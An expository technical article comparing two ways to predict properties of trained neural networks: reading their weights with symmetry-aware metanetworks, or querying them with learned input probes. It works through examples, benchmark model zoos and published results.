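# Reading a Neural Network's Weights or Querying It with Inputs: Two Ways to Predict the Properties of Trained Models

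## The task: predicting facts about a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training sets these numbers so that the network does some job, such as naming the digit in a picture. The result is a file of numbers, and since about 2020 researchers have used such files as data to train a second model, which takes a finished network as its input and predicts a fact about it, such as its accuracy on new images or the task it learned. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, call the whole field "weight space learning" and complain that similar ideas go by different names in different papers. For example, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, speak of learning "neural functionals", meaning mappings from a network to a list of numbers.

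The symbol f_θ stands for the target network, which is the network under study, and θ stands for all its weights and biases. Researchers disagree about whether the second model should read θ directly or run the target network on a few inputs and use the responses.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the task defined by Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, a learner receives n networks f_1, …, f_n with labels y_1, …, y_n and must produce a classifier C that predicts the label of an unseen network. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that each input is a network instead of, say, an image or a sentence. The collection of labelled networks is called a "model zoo". The label can be a category, a number or, as in *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026), a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes a network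 has.

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) defines a network's expected accuracy as the probability that it correctly classifies an image drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution of images and correct answers. Because the distribution is fixed, every θ has exactly one expected accuracy, so a correct mapping from weights to accuracy exists even though nobody can write it down. In practice, the researchers measure each network's accuracy on held-out test images and train the predictor to minimise its squared error against those measurements. The predictor only needs to be right about weights that training produces, which are a small part of all possible weights. A predictor that does well on one zoo is therefore not guaranteed to work on networks trained on other data or built to another design.

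### Why not just test the network?

The obvious way to learn a classifier's accuracy is to run it on labelled examples and count the errors. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that this "will likely provide a very strong baseline". They predict accuracy from the weights instead mainly because they want to find out what in the weights goes with good performance. They add that predicting from weights can take less computation than running the network on a test set, and might help to stop hopeless training runs early.

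Kahana and colleagues give a more practical reason. Public repositories such as Hugging Face hold more than a million models, and some come without a description of their training. Someone who downloads an undocumented model may have no suitable labelled data and may not know what such data would look like. Without that data they can't test the model, but a predictor trained on other, documented networks could still give an estimate. The benchmarks only partly match this situation, because whoever builds a zoo needs the test data to compute the labels, and the networks in a zoo usually resemble each other far more than the models in a public repository do.

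### One function, many sets of weights

A predictor that reads weights faces a problem that doesn't arise with images: very different lists of numbers can describe the same function. For example, consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by a weight, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU activation). The first neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1) and the second max(0, −x + 3). The output is 4 times the first plus 5 times the second, plus 1. If the two neurons swap places and each keeps its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, the numbers appear in a different order but the network computes the same function.

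| | Original order | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the input | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Hidden biases | −1, 3 | 3, −1 |
| Weights to the output | 4, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Output bias | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1 | 4·1 + 5·2 + 1 = 15 | 5·2 + 4·1 + 1 = 15 |
| Output at x = 4 | 4·7 + 5·0 + 1 = 29 | 5·0 + 4·7 + 1 = 29 |

Six of the seven numbers in θ have changed, but the output is the same for every x because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. As points in seven-dimensional space, the two versions of θ are about 7.2 apart, nearly as far as either is from zero (about 7.5). The swap has to be complete. If the weights to the output stay at 4 and 5 while the other four numbers are swapped, the output at x = 1 becomes 14, so the network computes a different function.

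This is called permutation symmetry. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and state it with matrices. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices before and after a hidden layer, b₁ is the layer's bias vector and P is a permutation matrix (a single 1 in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere), then replacing W₁ with PᵀW₁, b₁ with Pᵀb₁ and W₂ with W₂P does not change the network's function. The activation is applied to each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before it is the same as reordering them after it, and P and Pᵀ then cancel.

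A layer of two neurons has two possible orderings, and a layer of 32 has 32! = 32 × 31 × … × 1, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has about 6.9 × 10⁷⁰ equivalent versions. A predictor that treats θ as a plain list can give a different answer for each version. Training it on shuffled copies of every network is one remedy, but Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, warn that with so many orderings this can take vastly more computation.

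Rescaling, like reordering, can change a network's weights without changing its output. In the example above, we can multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10, giving 20 and −10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, giving 0.4, without changing the output. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow a larger set of such changes. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the query and key matrices in each attention head affect the result only through their product. Any invertible matrix can therefore be multiplied into one of them, and its inverse into the other, with the same result.

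### The standard test beds

Most of the evidence in this field comes from a handful of public model zoos.

| Test bed | Target networks | Number | What the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INRs and Fashion-MNIST INRs | One small network per image | 70,000 in each set | Class of the stored image |
| CIFAR10-GS | Image classifiers of one fixed design, 4,970 weights each | 29,999 | Test accuracy |
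| CNN Wild Park | Image classifiers of many designs | 117,241 snapshots of 2,800 networks | Test accuracy |
| MNIST-Transformers and AGNews-Transformers | Transformers with two blocks of two attention heads | 62,756 and 63,796 snapshots | Test accuracy |
| Recurrent-network zoos | Two-layer LSTMs with 32 hidden units per layer | 1,000 networks in each of two zoos, 9 snapshots per network | Training task |

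The networks in the first row are implicit neural representations, or INRs, each of which stores a single picture. An INR takes a pixel's position and outputs the brightness there, so running it at every position reproduces the picture. Navon and colleagues trained one INR for each image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), starting from new random weights each time. Each INR has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons with sine activations and one output, for a total of 1,185 weights and biases. The learner has to identify the digit or garment from the network. This task is useful because its labels are certain and because the information is in the function the network computes, spread over all the weights. It would be an odd application, since anyone can recover the 28 × 28 image by running the INR 784 times and then use an ordinary image classifier.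 Kofinas and colleagues note that methods working from INRs still do worse than networks applied to the original images.

CIFAR10-GS is part of the Small CNN Zoo of Unterthiner and colleagues. It consists of convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, trained to classify grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The researchers drew about 30,000 random combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, optimizer and dropout, and trained one network with each for 86 epochs, whether or not it was learning. Most of the networks are poor classifiers. The best reaches 56% accuracy, and the most common accuracy is around 10%, the same as guessing. The networks also don't overfit, meaning that their training and test accuracy hardly differ. High scores on this zoo therefore show that a predictor can tell successful training from failed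 training, but they are little evidence that it could spot a network that had memorised its training data.

Kofinas and colleagues built CNN Wild Park to include networks with different architectures. Its CNNs have between two and five layers and differ in filter size, number of channels, activation function and shortcuts between layers, so a predictor tied to one layout cannot process them all. The dataset has about 42 snapshots per network, so a predictor could succeed by recognising near-duplicates of snapshots in its training set. Kofinas and colleagues therefore kept all snapshots from the same run on the same side of the train–test split. Unterthiner and colleagues had used only one random seed per combination of settings for the same reason.

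In the transformer zoos, the task is again to predict accuracy. One set of networks classifies MNIST digits and the other sorts news texts by topic. Their accuracies cluster at the high end, so Tran and colleagues also report results on subsets that leave out networks below 20, 40, 60 or 80% accuracy. The networks that remain are more alike and harder to rank.

In the last row, the label is what the network was trained to do. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, trained two zoos of LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a memory. In one zoo, each LSTM learned an artificial language whose strings are a run of a's, then b's, c's and d's, where the numbers of b's, c's and d's each differ from the number of a's by a fixed amount. In the language with one more b, one fewer c and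 two more d's than a's, "abbddd" and "aabbbcdddd" are both correct. Each of the three differences can take six values, which gives 216 languages, and the learner must identify which one a given LSTM learned. In the other zoo, each LSTM classifies MNIST digits rotated by an angle chosen at random for that LSTM, and the learner must predict the angle.

In September 2026, Sarangi and colleagues still used all of these except the recurrent zoos, and they left language models to future work. The target networks are tiny by current standards. Unterthiner and colleagues estimate that even the smallest CNNs that pass 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 have around 200 times as many weights as those in their zoo.

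### How the field scores predicted accuracies

For INRs, the score is the share of correct classifications. For predicted test accuracies, papers usually report Kendall's τ, which measures how well the predictor ranks the networks. Suppose four networks have true accuracies of 30, 40, 50 and 55%, and the predictor says 35, 33, 48 and 60%. It orders five of the six pairs correctly but wrongly ranks the first network above the second. Kendall's τ is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A perfect order gives 1, a fully reversed order gives −1, and random guesses give values near 0.

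Without ties, a τ of 0.9 means that the predictor orders 95% of pairs correctly. The size of the errors does not affect τ. If the predictor had output 3, 4, 5 and 6%, τ would be a perfect 1, although every prediction would be far too low. The score is useful for picking the best of several models, but less informative about whether a particular model is good enough. It also depends on the mix of networks, because a zoo with many failed networks alongside good ones has many pairs that are easy to order.

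### Two ways in

Kahana and colleagues compare the task to analyzing an unknown computer program when only its compiled code is available. An analyst can study the code without running it (static analysis) or run it on chosen inputs and examine the outputs (dynamic analysis). They note that dynamic methods often do better on software. This led them to try the equivalent on neural networks, though the advantage might not have carried over.

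Weight-reading is the static approach, in which the predictor receives θ and never runs the target network. Herrmann and colleagues call such methods "mechanistic". The simplest version gives the predictor a few statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, the variance and some percentiles. These statistics do not depend on the order of the neurons, but they discard information about which neuron connects to which. More elaborate versions use a metanetwork, a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and has permutation symmetry built in.

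Input-probing is the dynamic approach, "functionalist" in the terms of Herrmann and colleagues. It uses a small set of inputs p_1, …, p_k, the probes, and usually feeds the same ones to every target network. A classifier C then makes its prediction from the responses alone:

ŷ = C(f(p_1), f(p_2), …, f(p_k))

Permutation symmetry is not a problem here. The small network from the example outputs 15 and 29 for the probes 1 and 4 in either ordering. The probes can be arbitrary inputs, or they can be trained together with C. Some methods combine the two approaches. Kofinas and colleagues, for instance, give their metanetwork the target network's weights along with its responses to learned inputs.

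The word "probe" has a better-known meaning in research on how neural networks work inside, where a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one network's hidden activations to find out, for example, whether they encode the grammatical role of a word. Its training examples are inputs to that one network, whereas in input-probing the probe is itself an input and the training examples are whole networks. Heo, Seo and Yoo use the word in a third way, for vectors that they multiply with a single weight matrix of the target network, without running the whole network. Below, "single-layer probing" refers to that technique, and "probe" on its own always means an input to the target network.

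## The case for reading the weights

A network's weights θ and its architecture, the recipe for combining them, together determine its output for every possible input. This is the main argument for reading the weights, since a set of responses covers only the inputs that someone chose to try.

Weight-reading also needs no input data. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al.) presents it as a way to draw conclusions about networks "without having to evaluate them on many different inputs". Unterthiner and colleagues found that a predictor built from networks trained on one image dataset could rank networks trained on another. A predictor built from very small CNNs could also rank much larger ones fairly well.

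Finally, the weights hold information that a network's behaviour does not show. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) gives the norm of the weights as an example, since two networks can compute the same function with weights of different norms.

The information in θ can be hard to extract. The methods below differ in how much of it they keep and how they handle the arbitrary order of the neurons.

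### Layer statistics and flattened weights

The simplest method, now known as StatNN, comes from Unterthiner and colleagues. For each of the four layers of their CNNs, they compute the mean, variance and five percentiles (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100) of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases. The resulting 56 numbers per network (4 × 2 × 7) are the inputs to an ordinary regression model.

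Reordering the neurons leaves these statistics the same, but so do some changes that affect the network's output. In the small network from the previous section, swapping the two output weights, 4 and 5, changes the output at x = 1 from 15 to 14. Each layer still contains the same numbers, so StatNN makes the same prediction for both networks.

Flattening θ into one long list keeps all the numbers, but the list depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons. Unterthiner and colleagues also tried this. With their best regression model, all 4,970 weights explained 97.0% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR10-GS, and the 56 statistics explained 98.4%. The predictor did slightly better with almost 99% fewer numbers, partly because a short list is easier to learn from and partly because the statistics do not depend on the order of the neurons.

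To improve results with the flat list, Navon and colleagues tried training on shuffled copies and, separately, aligning the networks first by reordering their neurons to match as closely as possible. On the MNIST INRs, shuffling raised accuracy from 18% to 29% and alignment raised it to 59%, compared with 86% for a design with the symmetry built in. Finding a good alignment is hard, and it gets harder with larger networks and larger zoos.

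### Equivariant layers

Building in the symmetry takes two kinds of map. If σθ is the weights θ after a reordering σ of the hidden neurons, a map P is invariant when P(σθ) = P(θ), so reordering has no effect on the result. A map T is equivariant when T(σθ) = σT(θ), so reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. A predicted accuracy should be invariant, but a method that is invariant from its first step, like StatNN, loses the details of individual neurons immediately. Zhou, Finn and Harrison's *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) describes the usual solution of stacking several equivariant layers, so that each weight keeps its own value, and summing over the neurons only at the end, which makes the final result invariant.

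Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, worked out what such a layer must look like. Let W⁽ⁱ⁾ⱼₖ be the weight from neuron k in layer i − 1 to neuron j in layer i, and let a star stand for a sum over that index. Leaving out the biases, the layer replaces each weight with

Σₛ aₛ W⁽ˢ⁾⋆⋆ + b₁ W⁽ⁱ⁾⋆ₖ + b₂ W⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ₖ⋆ + c₁ W⁽ⁱ⁾ⱼ⋆ + c₂ W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾⋆ⱼ + d W⁽ⁱ⁾ⱼₖ

The first term adds up the totals of all the weight matrices. The b terms are the sums of the weights leaving and entering neuron k, the c terms are the sums of the weights entering and leaving neuron j, and the last term is the weight itself. Training sets the coefficients a, b, c and d. They can differ between layers of the target network but not between neurons of the same layer, so reordering the neurons only reorders the results. Zhou and colleagues prove that every linear equivariant map has this form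 if all neurons can be reordered.

An equivariant layer needs far fewer coefficients than an unrestricted linear layer. For an INR with 1,185 weights and biases, an unrestricted layer needs 1,185², or about 1.4 million, for each pair of input and output channels. The number in an equivariant layer grows with the square of the number of layers in the INR and does not depend on their width.

The formula treats even the input and output neurons as interchangeable, but swapping two outputs of a digit classifier changes its answers. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by adding position codes to the first and last layers. They also derive a larger version of the layer that allows only hidden neurons to be reordered. This version is mathematically equivalent to the layer that Navon and colleagues build from sums, copies and ordinary linear maps in their Deep Weight-Space Networks (DWSNets). Navon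 and colleagues list three drawbacks of their design: it fits only one target architecture at a time, is somewhat complicated to implement, and was hard to train on some tasks.

### The network as a graph

Representing a neural network as a graph avoids the need to derive new layers for every architecture. Kofinas and colleagues turn each neuron into a node and each connection into an edge, with the biases as node features and the weights as edge features. They then process the graph with a graph neural network, which is already equivariant to any reordering of the nodes. They give each input and output node its own code to keep these nodes distinct, while all the neurons in a hidden layer share one.

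In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) developed a similar design at about the same time. They add one extra node per layer and put the biases on the edges that leave it, so that a layer's biases can influence each other directly. For convolutions, they use one node per channel and one edge per weight. A graph of the full computation would be much larger, because a convolution applies the same few weights at many positions. For example, a 2 × 2 filter has four weights but can produce 1,024 activations on a 32 × 32 image.

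Graph neural networks work by message passing, in which each node updates its value using the values of its neighbours. The table below shows one step on the example network. The hidden and output nodes start at their biases (−1, 3 and 1). The input node has no bias and starts at 1. In each step, a node multiplies the value of every node that feeds it by the weight on the connecting edge and adds the products to its own bias. Hidden nodes then replace a negative result with zero. All nodes update at once, so the output node uses the hidden nodes' starting values.

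| Node | Original order | After the neurons swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| First hidden neuron | max(0, −1 + 2·1) = 1 | max(0, 3 + (−1)·1) = 2 |
| Second hidden neuron | max(0, 3 + (−1)·1) = 2 | max(0, −1 + 2·1) = 1 |
| Output | 1 + 4·(−1) + 5·3 = 12 | 1 + 5·3 + 4·(−1) = 12 |
| Sum over all nodes | 16 | 16 |

The hidden values swap along with the neurons, so the step is equivariant. The sum stays at 16, so the pooled result is invariant. If only the two output weights swap, the output node gets 1 + 5·(−1) + 4·3 = 8 and the sum drops to 12, so one step is enough to distinguish the two networks that StatNN can't.

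In a real graph metanetwork, small trained networks replace the fixed multiplication and addition:

mᵢ = Σⱼ MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ), then hᵢ ← UPD(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the list of values at node i, eᵢⱼ holds the features of the edge from j to i, and MSG and UPD are the trained parts. Messages usually travel in both directions, and the edges update their features too. The order of the neurons still doesn't affect the pooled result, because each node adds up its messages.

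### Simulating a forward pass

A second step on the same graph gives the output node the value 1 + 4·1 + 5·2 = 15, which is the network's output at x = 1. The input node started at 1, and the update rule does the same computation as a neuron, so two steps of message passing run the two-layer network on the input 1.

Navon and colleagues proved a general version of this for DWSNets, which can approximate the output of any ReLU network of a given shape to any precision, as long as the weights and inputs stay within fixed bounds. Lim and colleagues extended the result to feedforward networks of any design, although their proof uses the full computation graph and they leave the compact graph for convolutions to future work. Kofinas and colleagues used the idea to guide their design, multiplying edge values by node values in their messages because a forward pass consists largely of multiplying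 weights by activations.

The result implies that a weight-reading metanetwork can, in principle, match any input-prober that uses a fixed set of probes. Suppose the input-prober feeds the probes p_1, …, p_k to each target network and applies a classifier C to the responses. The metanetwork can store the same probes among its own trained parameters, compute f(p_1), …, f(p_k) internally from θ, and then apply C.

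The proofs don't guarantee that training will find this solution. Message passing that moves one layer at a time also needs at least as many steps as the target network has layers. Kofinas and colleagues optionally give the metanetwork the target network's responses to learned inputs as extra node features, so it doesn't have to compute them.

### Are the designs equally powerful?

Building symmetry into a metanetwork restricts what it can compute and could rule out something useful. Until 2026, there were only partial results on this question. For example, Lim and colleagues had shown that graph metanetworks can reproduce StatNN and one version of Zhou and colleagues' layers. Dayan and colleagues then compared six designs on fully connected networks: DWSNets, both versions of Zhou and colleagues' networks, the graph designs of Lim and colleagues and of Kofinas and colleagues, and neural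 functional transformers (NFTs), which process the weights with attention.

They proved that the first five are equally expressive. If one of them can approximate a map on a closed and bounded set of weights, so can the other four. The proof shows how to imitate each design's layers with those of another. NFTs are the exception, because their attention mechanism differs from the other designs on some sets of weights. The difference disappears when no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. Trained networks normally meet this condition, but rounding the weights to a few bits makes equal biases more likely.

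In their second main theorem, Dayan and colleagues proved that these metanetworks can approximate every continuous function-level property to any precision on any closed and bounded set of weights. If two target networks compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input, and a metanetwork that simulates the forward pass on that input can tell them apart. Networks that no metanetwork can tell apart therefore compute the same function, so they share every function-level property. An existing approximation theorem, similar to the classical Stone–Weierstrass theorem, then shows that being able to tell the networks apart is enough to approximate the property.

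The theorem requires continuity, but test accuracy moves in small jumps as single images change from wrong to right, so strictly speaking the theorem covers a smoothed version of accuracy. It also does not specify how large the metanetwork must be or how many training examples it needs. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, list results for DWSNets and for the version of Zhou and colleagues' design whose layers are mathematically equivalent. DWSNets score 86% on the MNIST INRs against 79% for the other design, but 67% against 69% on the Fashion-MNIST INRs. Since the two designs can represent the same maps, these differences must come from how well they train and generalise, which the theorem does not cover.

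### Symmetries beyond reordering

One objection to these designs is that rescaling a neuron's weights, like reordering neurons, can leave the network's function unchanged. A metanetwork built only for reordering can give different predictions before and after a rescaling. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) applied random rescalings to ReLU networks from the Small CNN Zoo. With factors of up to 10,000, Kendall's τ fell from 0.92 to 0.52 for StatNN and from 0.93 to 0.60 for Zhou and colleagues' hidden-neuron version. It fell by only about 0.05 for the graph design of Kofinas and colleagues. Ordinary training does not produce rescalings this extreme, so the test is weak evidence about performance on a typical zoo. It matters more if someone might alter a network's weights on purpose, because rescaling is easy and does not change the network's behaviour.

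The solution is to build in the additional symmetry. In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024) look for pairs of numbers a and b such that the activation function σ satisfies σ(ax) = bσ(x) for every x. For ReLU, any positive a works, with b = a. For tanh and sine, a can only be 1 or −1, so the only rescaling is a change of sign. Their ScaleGMN passes messages that are equivariant to these changes as well as to reordering. Some quantities don't depend on the scale. In the example network, the first hidden neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight is 2·4 = 8 before a rescaling by 10 and 20·0.4 = 8 after it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, ScaleGMN can simulate a network's forward pass and its backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training.

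Attention has other symmetries besides the one in a head's query and key weights described in the previous section. The value and output weights have a matching one, and reordering the heads of a layer does not change its function either. Early graph designs handled only some of these symmetries correctly. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that the attention graph of Kofinas and colleagues leaves out which head a neuron belongs to, so it treats some reorderings as equivalent although they change the function. Lim and colleagues give each head a fixed label, which prevents this error but makes two orderings of the same heads look different. The transformer metanetwork that Tran, Vo and colleagues introduced in 2024 handles the full set of symmetries, but the computation its layers require grows with the cube of the embedding width.

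Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) ask whether strict equivariance is necessary. When a metanetwork edits a network and outputs new weights, two versions of the same input network should produce outputs that compute the same function, but those outputs don't have to differ by the same reordering or rescaling as the inputs. The condition T(gθ) = gT(θ) can therefore be relaxed to T(gθ) = g′T(θ), where g′ is any symmetry of the network and may depend on g and θ. They call this quasi-equivariance. To achieve it, they use a small network to compute a rescaling from θ, always close to 1, and apply it to the output of an ordinary equivariant layer.

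A predicted accuracy must still be strictly invariant, so quasi-equivariant layers can help predict it only as intermediate steps. The gains so far are small. On the ReLU networks, adding these layers to an existing design raised τ from 0.922 to 0.926 with 4% more parameters, while enlarging the same design by 69% raised it to 0.923. Tran and colleagues have not yet applied the idea to graph metanetworks, and it adds nothing for activations such as tanh, whose symmetries do not include continuous rescaling.

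### Target networks of different designs

A predictor for public model repositories has to handle many architectures, and representing networks as graphs made this possible. Lim and colleagues built a zoo of about 30,000 image classifiers of five types, including residual networks (with shortcuts between layers) and vision transformers (transformers that process an image as a sequence of patches). Their metanetwork, trained only on narrower networks and tested on wider ones, reached a τ of 0.78, against 0.57 for a predictor that reads the flattened weights. *Universal Neural Functionals* instead automated the derivation of equivariant layers, but someone still has to specify which dimensions of which weight tensors correspond.

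Kozyra and Bronstein (October 2026) derive that specification from the network's code. Their compiler traces a model written in PyTorch, a programming library, and finds which sets of coordinates must be reordered together. For example, if a network adds two vectors, any reordering of one must also apply to the other. Each set becomes a single node, called an interface. A transformer with about 85 million parameters has 301 interfaces, compared with about 84,000 neurons. With so few nodes, every node can exchange information with every other in a single step. The encoder still keeps features for the individual weights and updates them with equivariant layers.

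To test it, they trained 1,200 vision transformers with 100 different architectures and measured how well a predictor could rank the 12 networks of an architecture absent from its training data. Their encoder reached an average τ of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier design. On architectures larger than any in the training set, the figures were 0.75 and 0.58. Removing the exchange of information between all interfaces lowered τ for a smaller version of the encoder from 0.71 to 0.33. Most of its performance therefore depends on that exchange, which is practical only when there are few enough nodes.

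These results come from one training run per method and one family of transformers, so they do not show that a predictor can transfer between architectures, such as from convolutional networks to transformers. The compiler also rejects models with cross-attention or rotary position embeddings, so the method cannot yet process the many current language models that use rotary embeddings.

### The cost of a node for every neuron

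Reading the weights avoids running the target network but does not necessarily save computation. For a network with L layers of width d, a graph metanetwork with K rounds of message passing and w values per node takes time proportional to Ld²Kw². A single forward pass through the target network takes time proportional to Ld². With four rounds and 64 values per node, reading the weights takes roughly as much computation as 16,000 forward passes, leaving aside constant factors. Memory is often the tighter limit, because the metanetwork must store features for every weight.

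*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reduces the computation by merging nodes. Its metanetwork runs one or a few rounds of message passing on the full graph, then pools the neurons of each layer or attention head into one node and continues on the smaller graph, where later rounds take almost no computation. For a vision transformer with about 21 million parameters, pooling shrinks the graph from 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges to 208 nodes and 363 edges at the head level, or 88 nodes and 123 edges at the layer level. The design includes older methods as special cases. It becomes a form of StatNN if it pools with fixed statistics before any message passing, and an ordinary graph metanetwork if it never pools.

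On these transformers, an ordinary graph metanetwork with more than one round did not fit in the GPU's 64 GB of memory. With a single round, it ranked the networks by accuracy with a τ of 0.80, below StatNN's 0.88. Most versions of the hierarchical design did better than both, with τ as high as 0.94, although one reached only 0.86. On residual networks with about 11 million parameters, pooling made almost no difference when training data was plentiful, but with a tenth of the data it raised τ from 0.74 to about 0.85. Losing detail about individual neurons after the first round evidently did little harm to accuracy prediction, though it might do more harm when predicting a property that depends on a few particular neurons.

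Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested models with up to 86 million parameters and acknowledge that billion-parameter models remain difficult. Kozyra and Bronstein completed training steps on a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 with one 80 GB GPU. They used random weights and made-up labels, so their experiment shows that the computation fits in memory but not that the predictions would be accurate.

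## The case for querying with inputs

Supporters of querying a network with inputs argue that most questions about a network concern only what it does, and that running it is the direct way to answer them. Han and colleagues write that such methods represent a network "according to how it acts rather than how it is built".

Input-probing also needs none of the symmetry rules built into metanetworks. A predictor that receives only outputs is unaffected by every symmetry of the weights, including any that nobody has identified. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, point out that the responses do not depend on the architecture either. They train one network to generate the weights of another, and the invariance also helps there, because the gradients from a predictor that uses only responses never push the generator towards weight changes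 that leave the responses unchanged.

Sarangi and colleagues prove that a finite number of probes is enough to determine the whole function of a network with smooth activations such as tanh. This weakens the objection that responses cover only the inputs someone chose to try. The case for input-probing began in reinforcement learning, though, and was mostly empirical at first.

### Policy fingerprinting

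In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function, usually a neural network, that receives the state of an environment (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and outputs an action. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. In *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), Harb, Schaul and colleagues wanted to predict a policy's expected return from the policy itself. With such a predictor, they could improve a policy by following the gradient of the predicted return, without running the policy in the environment again.

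"Policy Evaluation Networks" feeds each policy a few artificial states, called probing states, and gives the predictor the resulting actions instead of the policy's flattened weights. The paper calls this "network fingerprinting".

The justification starts with the simplest policy, a linear one that multiplies the state s by a weight vector θ to output a single number, θᵀs. A weight-reader that receives θ and multiplies it by a matrix W in its first layer computes θᵀW. An input-prober that collects its probing states in the columns of a matrix φ receives the responses θᵀφ, which are identical to θᵀW if φ = W. For example, the policy 2s₁ − s₂ has θ = (2, −1). A first-layer neuron with weights (3, 1) computes 2·3 + (−1)·1 = 5, which is also the policy's output in the state (3, 1). For linear policies, choosing n probing states is therefore the same as choosing the weights of n first-layer neurons,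 so input-probing can provide everything that the weight-reader's first layer computes. The argument does not extend to policies with hidden layers, because their responses are no longer linear in the weights.

Harb and colleagues tested both cases on Cart Pole, a task in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They generated 1,000 random policies, measured each one's return over 100 episodes, and trained the predictor only on policies with a return of 30 or less, out of a possible 100. Then they took five new random policies and improved them by following the predictor's gradient. With linear policies, flattened weights and fingerprints worked about equally well, as the argument implies, and both led to returns of around 70. With a hidden layer of 30 neurons, flattened weights did not work at all, while a fingerprint of 20 probing states brought all five policies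 close to the maximum. That fingerprint has only 40 numbers, because the policy outputs two action probabilities per state. However, they compared fingerprints only with a plain list of weights, since the equivariant designs did not exist yet.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, applied fingerprinting to much larger policies, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 70,000 weights. They compare the predictor to a teacher who must work out which questions to ask students and how to mark the answers. In their main experiments, they used 200 probing states and alternated between training the predictor and improving the policy.

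They then looked at how few states were needed. On Swimmer, a simulated worm that has to move forward, they trained a predictor with five probing states and picked three of them by hand. They recorded a near-optimal policy's actions in those three states, six numbers in total, and trained a new, randomly initialised network to reproduce only these three state–action pairs. The new network reached a return of 355, compared with 364 for the policy it copied. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, five states were enough to reach 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original, even though two of the five were states the robot could not be in.

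This striking result depends as much on the task as on the method. Three points are too few to determine a network's 70,000 weights, and they produce a good swimmer only because a newly trained network interpolates smoothly between them and smooth behaviour happens to suit the worm. Faccio and colleagues conclude that success on some popular benchmarks depends on a few crucial state–action pairs. On the two-legged Walker, however, their predictor needed at least 50 probing states before it could produce policies with a return above 2,000.

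Faccio and colleagues also found evidence that responses carry over between architectures. After training the predictor on policies with hidden layers, they used it to improve a linear policy, which reached a return of 345, against 360 for the best network in training. They also treated small image classifiers as policies, with the negative of the classification loss as the reward. The probes began as random noise, and some came to look like handwritten digits during training, although the predictor was trained only on networks and their losses, not on images of digits. They then trained the predictor on classifiers with at most 12% accuracy, close to guessing, and followed its gradient to get a new classifier to about 65%.

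The idea is still in use in reinforcement learning. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a predictor that runs the policy on learned probing states and processes the policy's actions and hidden activations together.

### How the probes learn

Kahana and colleagues applied the simplest form of the technique, which they call vanilla probing, to the standard model zoos. The classifier C is a small ordinary network. The probes start as random values, and training adjusts them together with the weights of C while the target networks stay fixed.

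Each training step takes a batch of labelled networks, feeds all k probes to each, passes the responses to C, and compares the predictions with the labels. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, then runs backwards through C and on through the target networks to the probes. If rₙ = fₙ(p) is the response of network n to the probe p, and Lₙ is the prediction error on that network, the gradient for the probe is

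∂L/∂p = Σₙ (∂Lₙ/∂rₙ) · fₙ′(p)

The first factor is how the error would change if the response were a little higher, and the second is how the response would change if the probe moved. The two-neuron network from the first section outputs 15 at p = 1. Both neurons are active there, so the slope is 4·2 + 5·(−1) = 3, and moving the probe to 1.1 raises the response to 15.3. Other networks in the batch have different slopes at the same point, and the sum moves the probe toward where the responses of the whole batch are most useful to C. Swapping the two neurons leaves the slope at 3, so their order doesn't affect training, just as it doesn't affect prediction.

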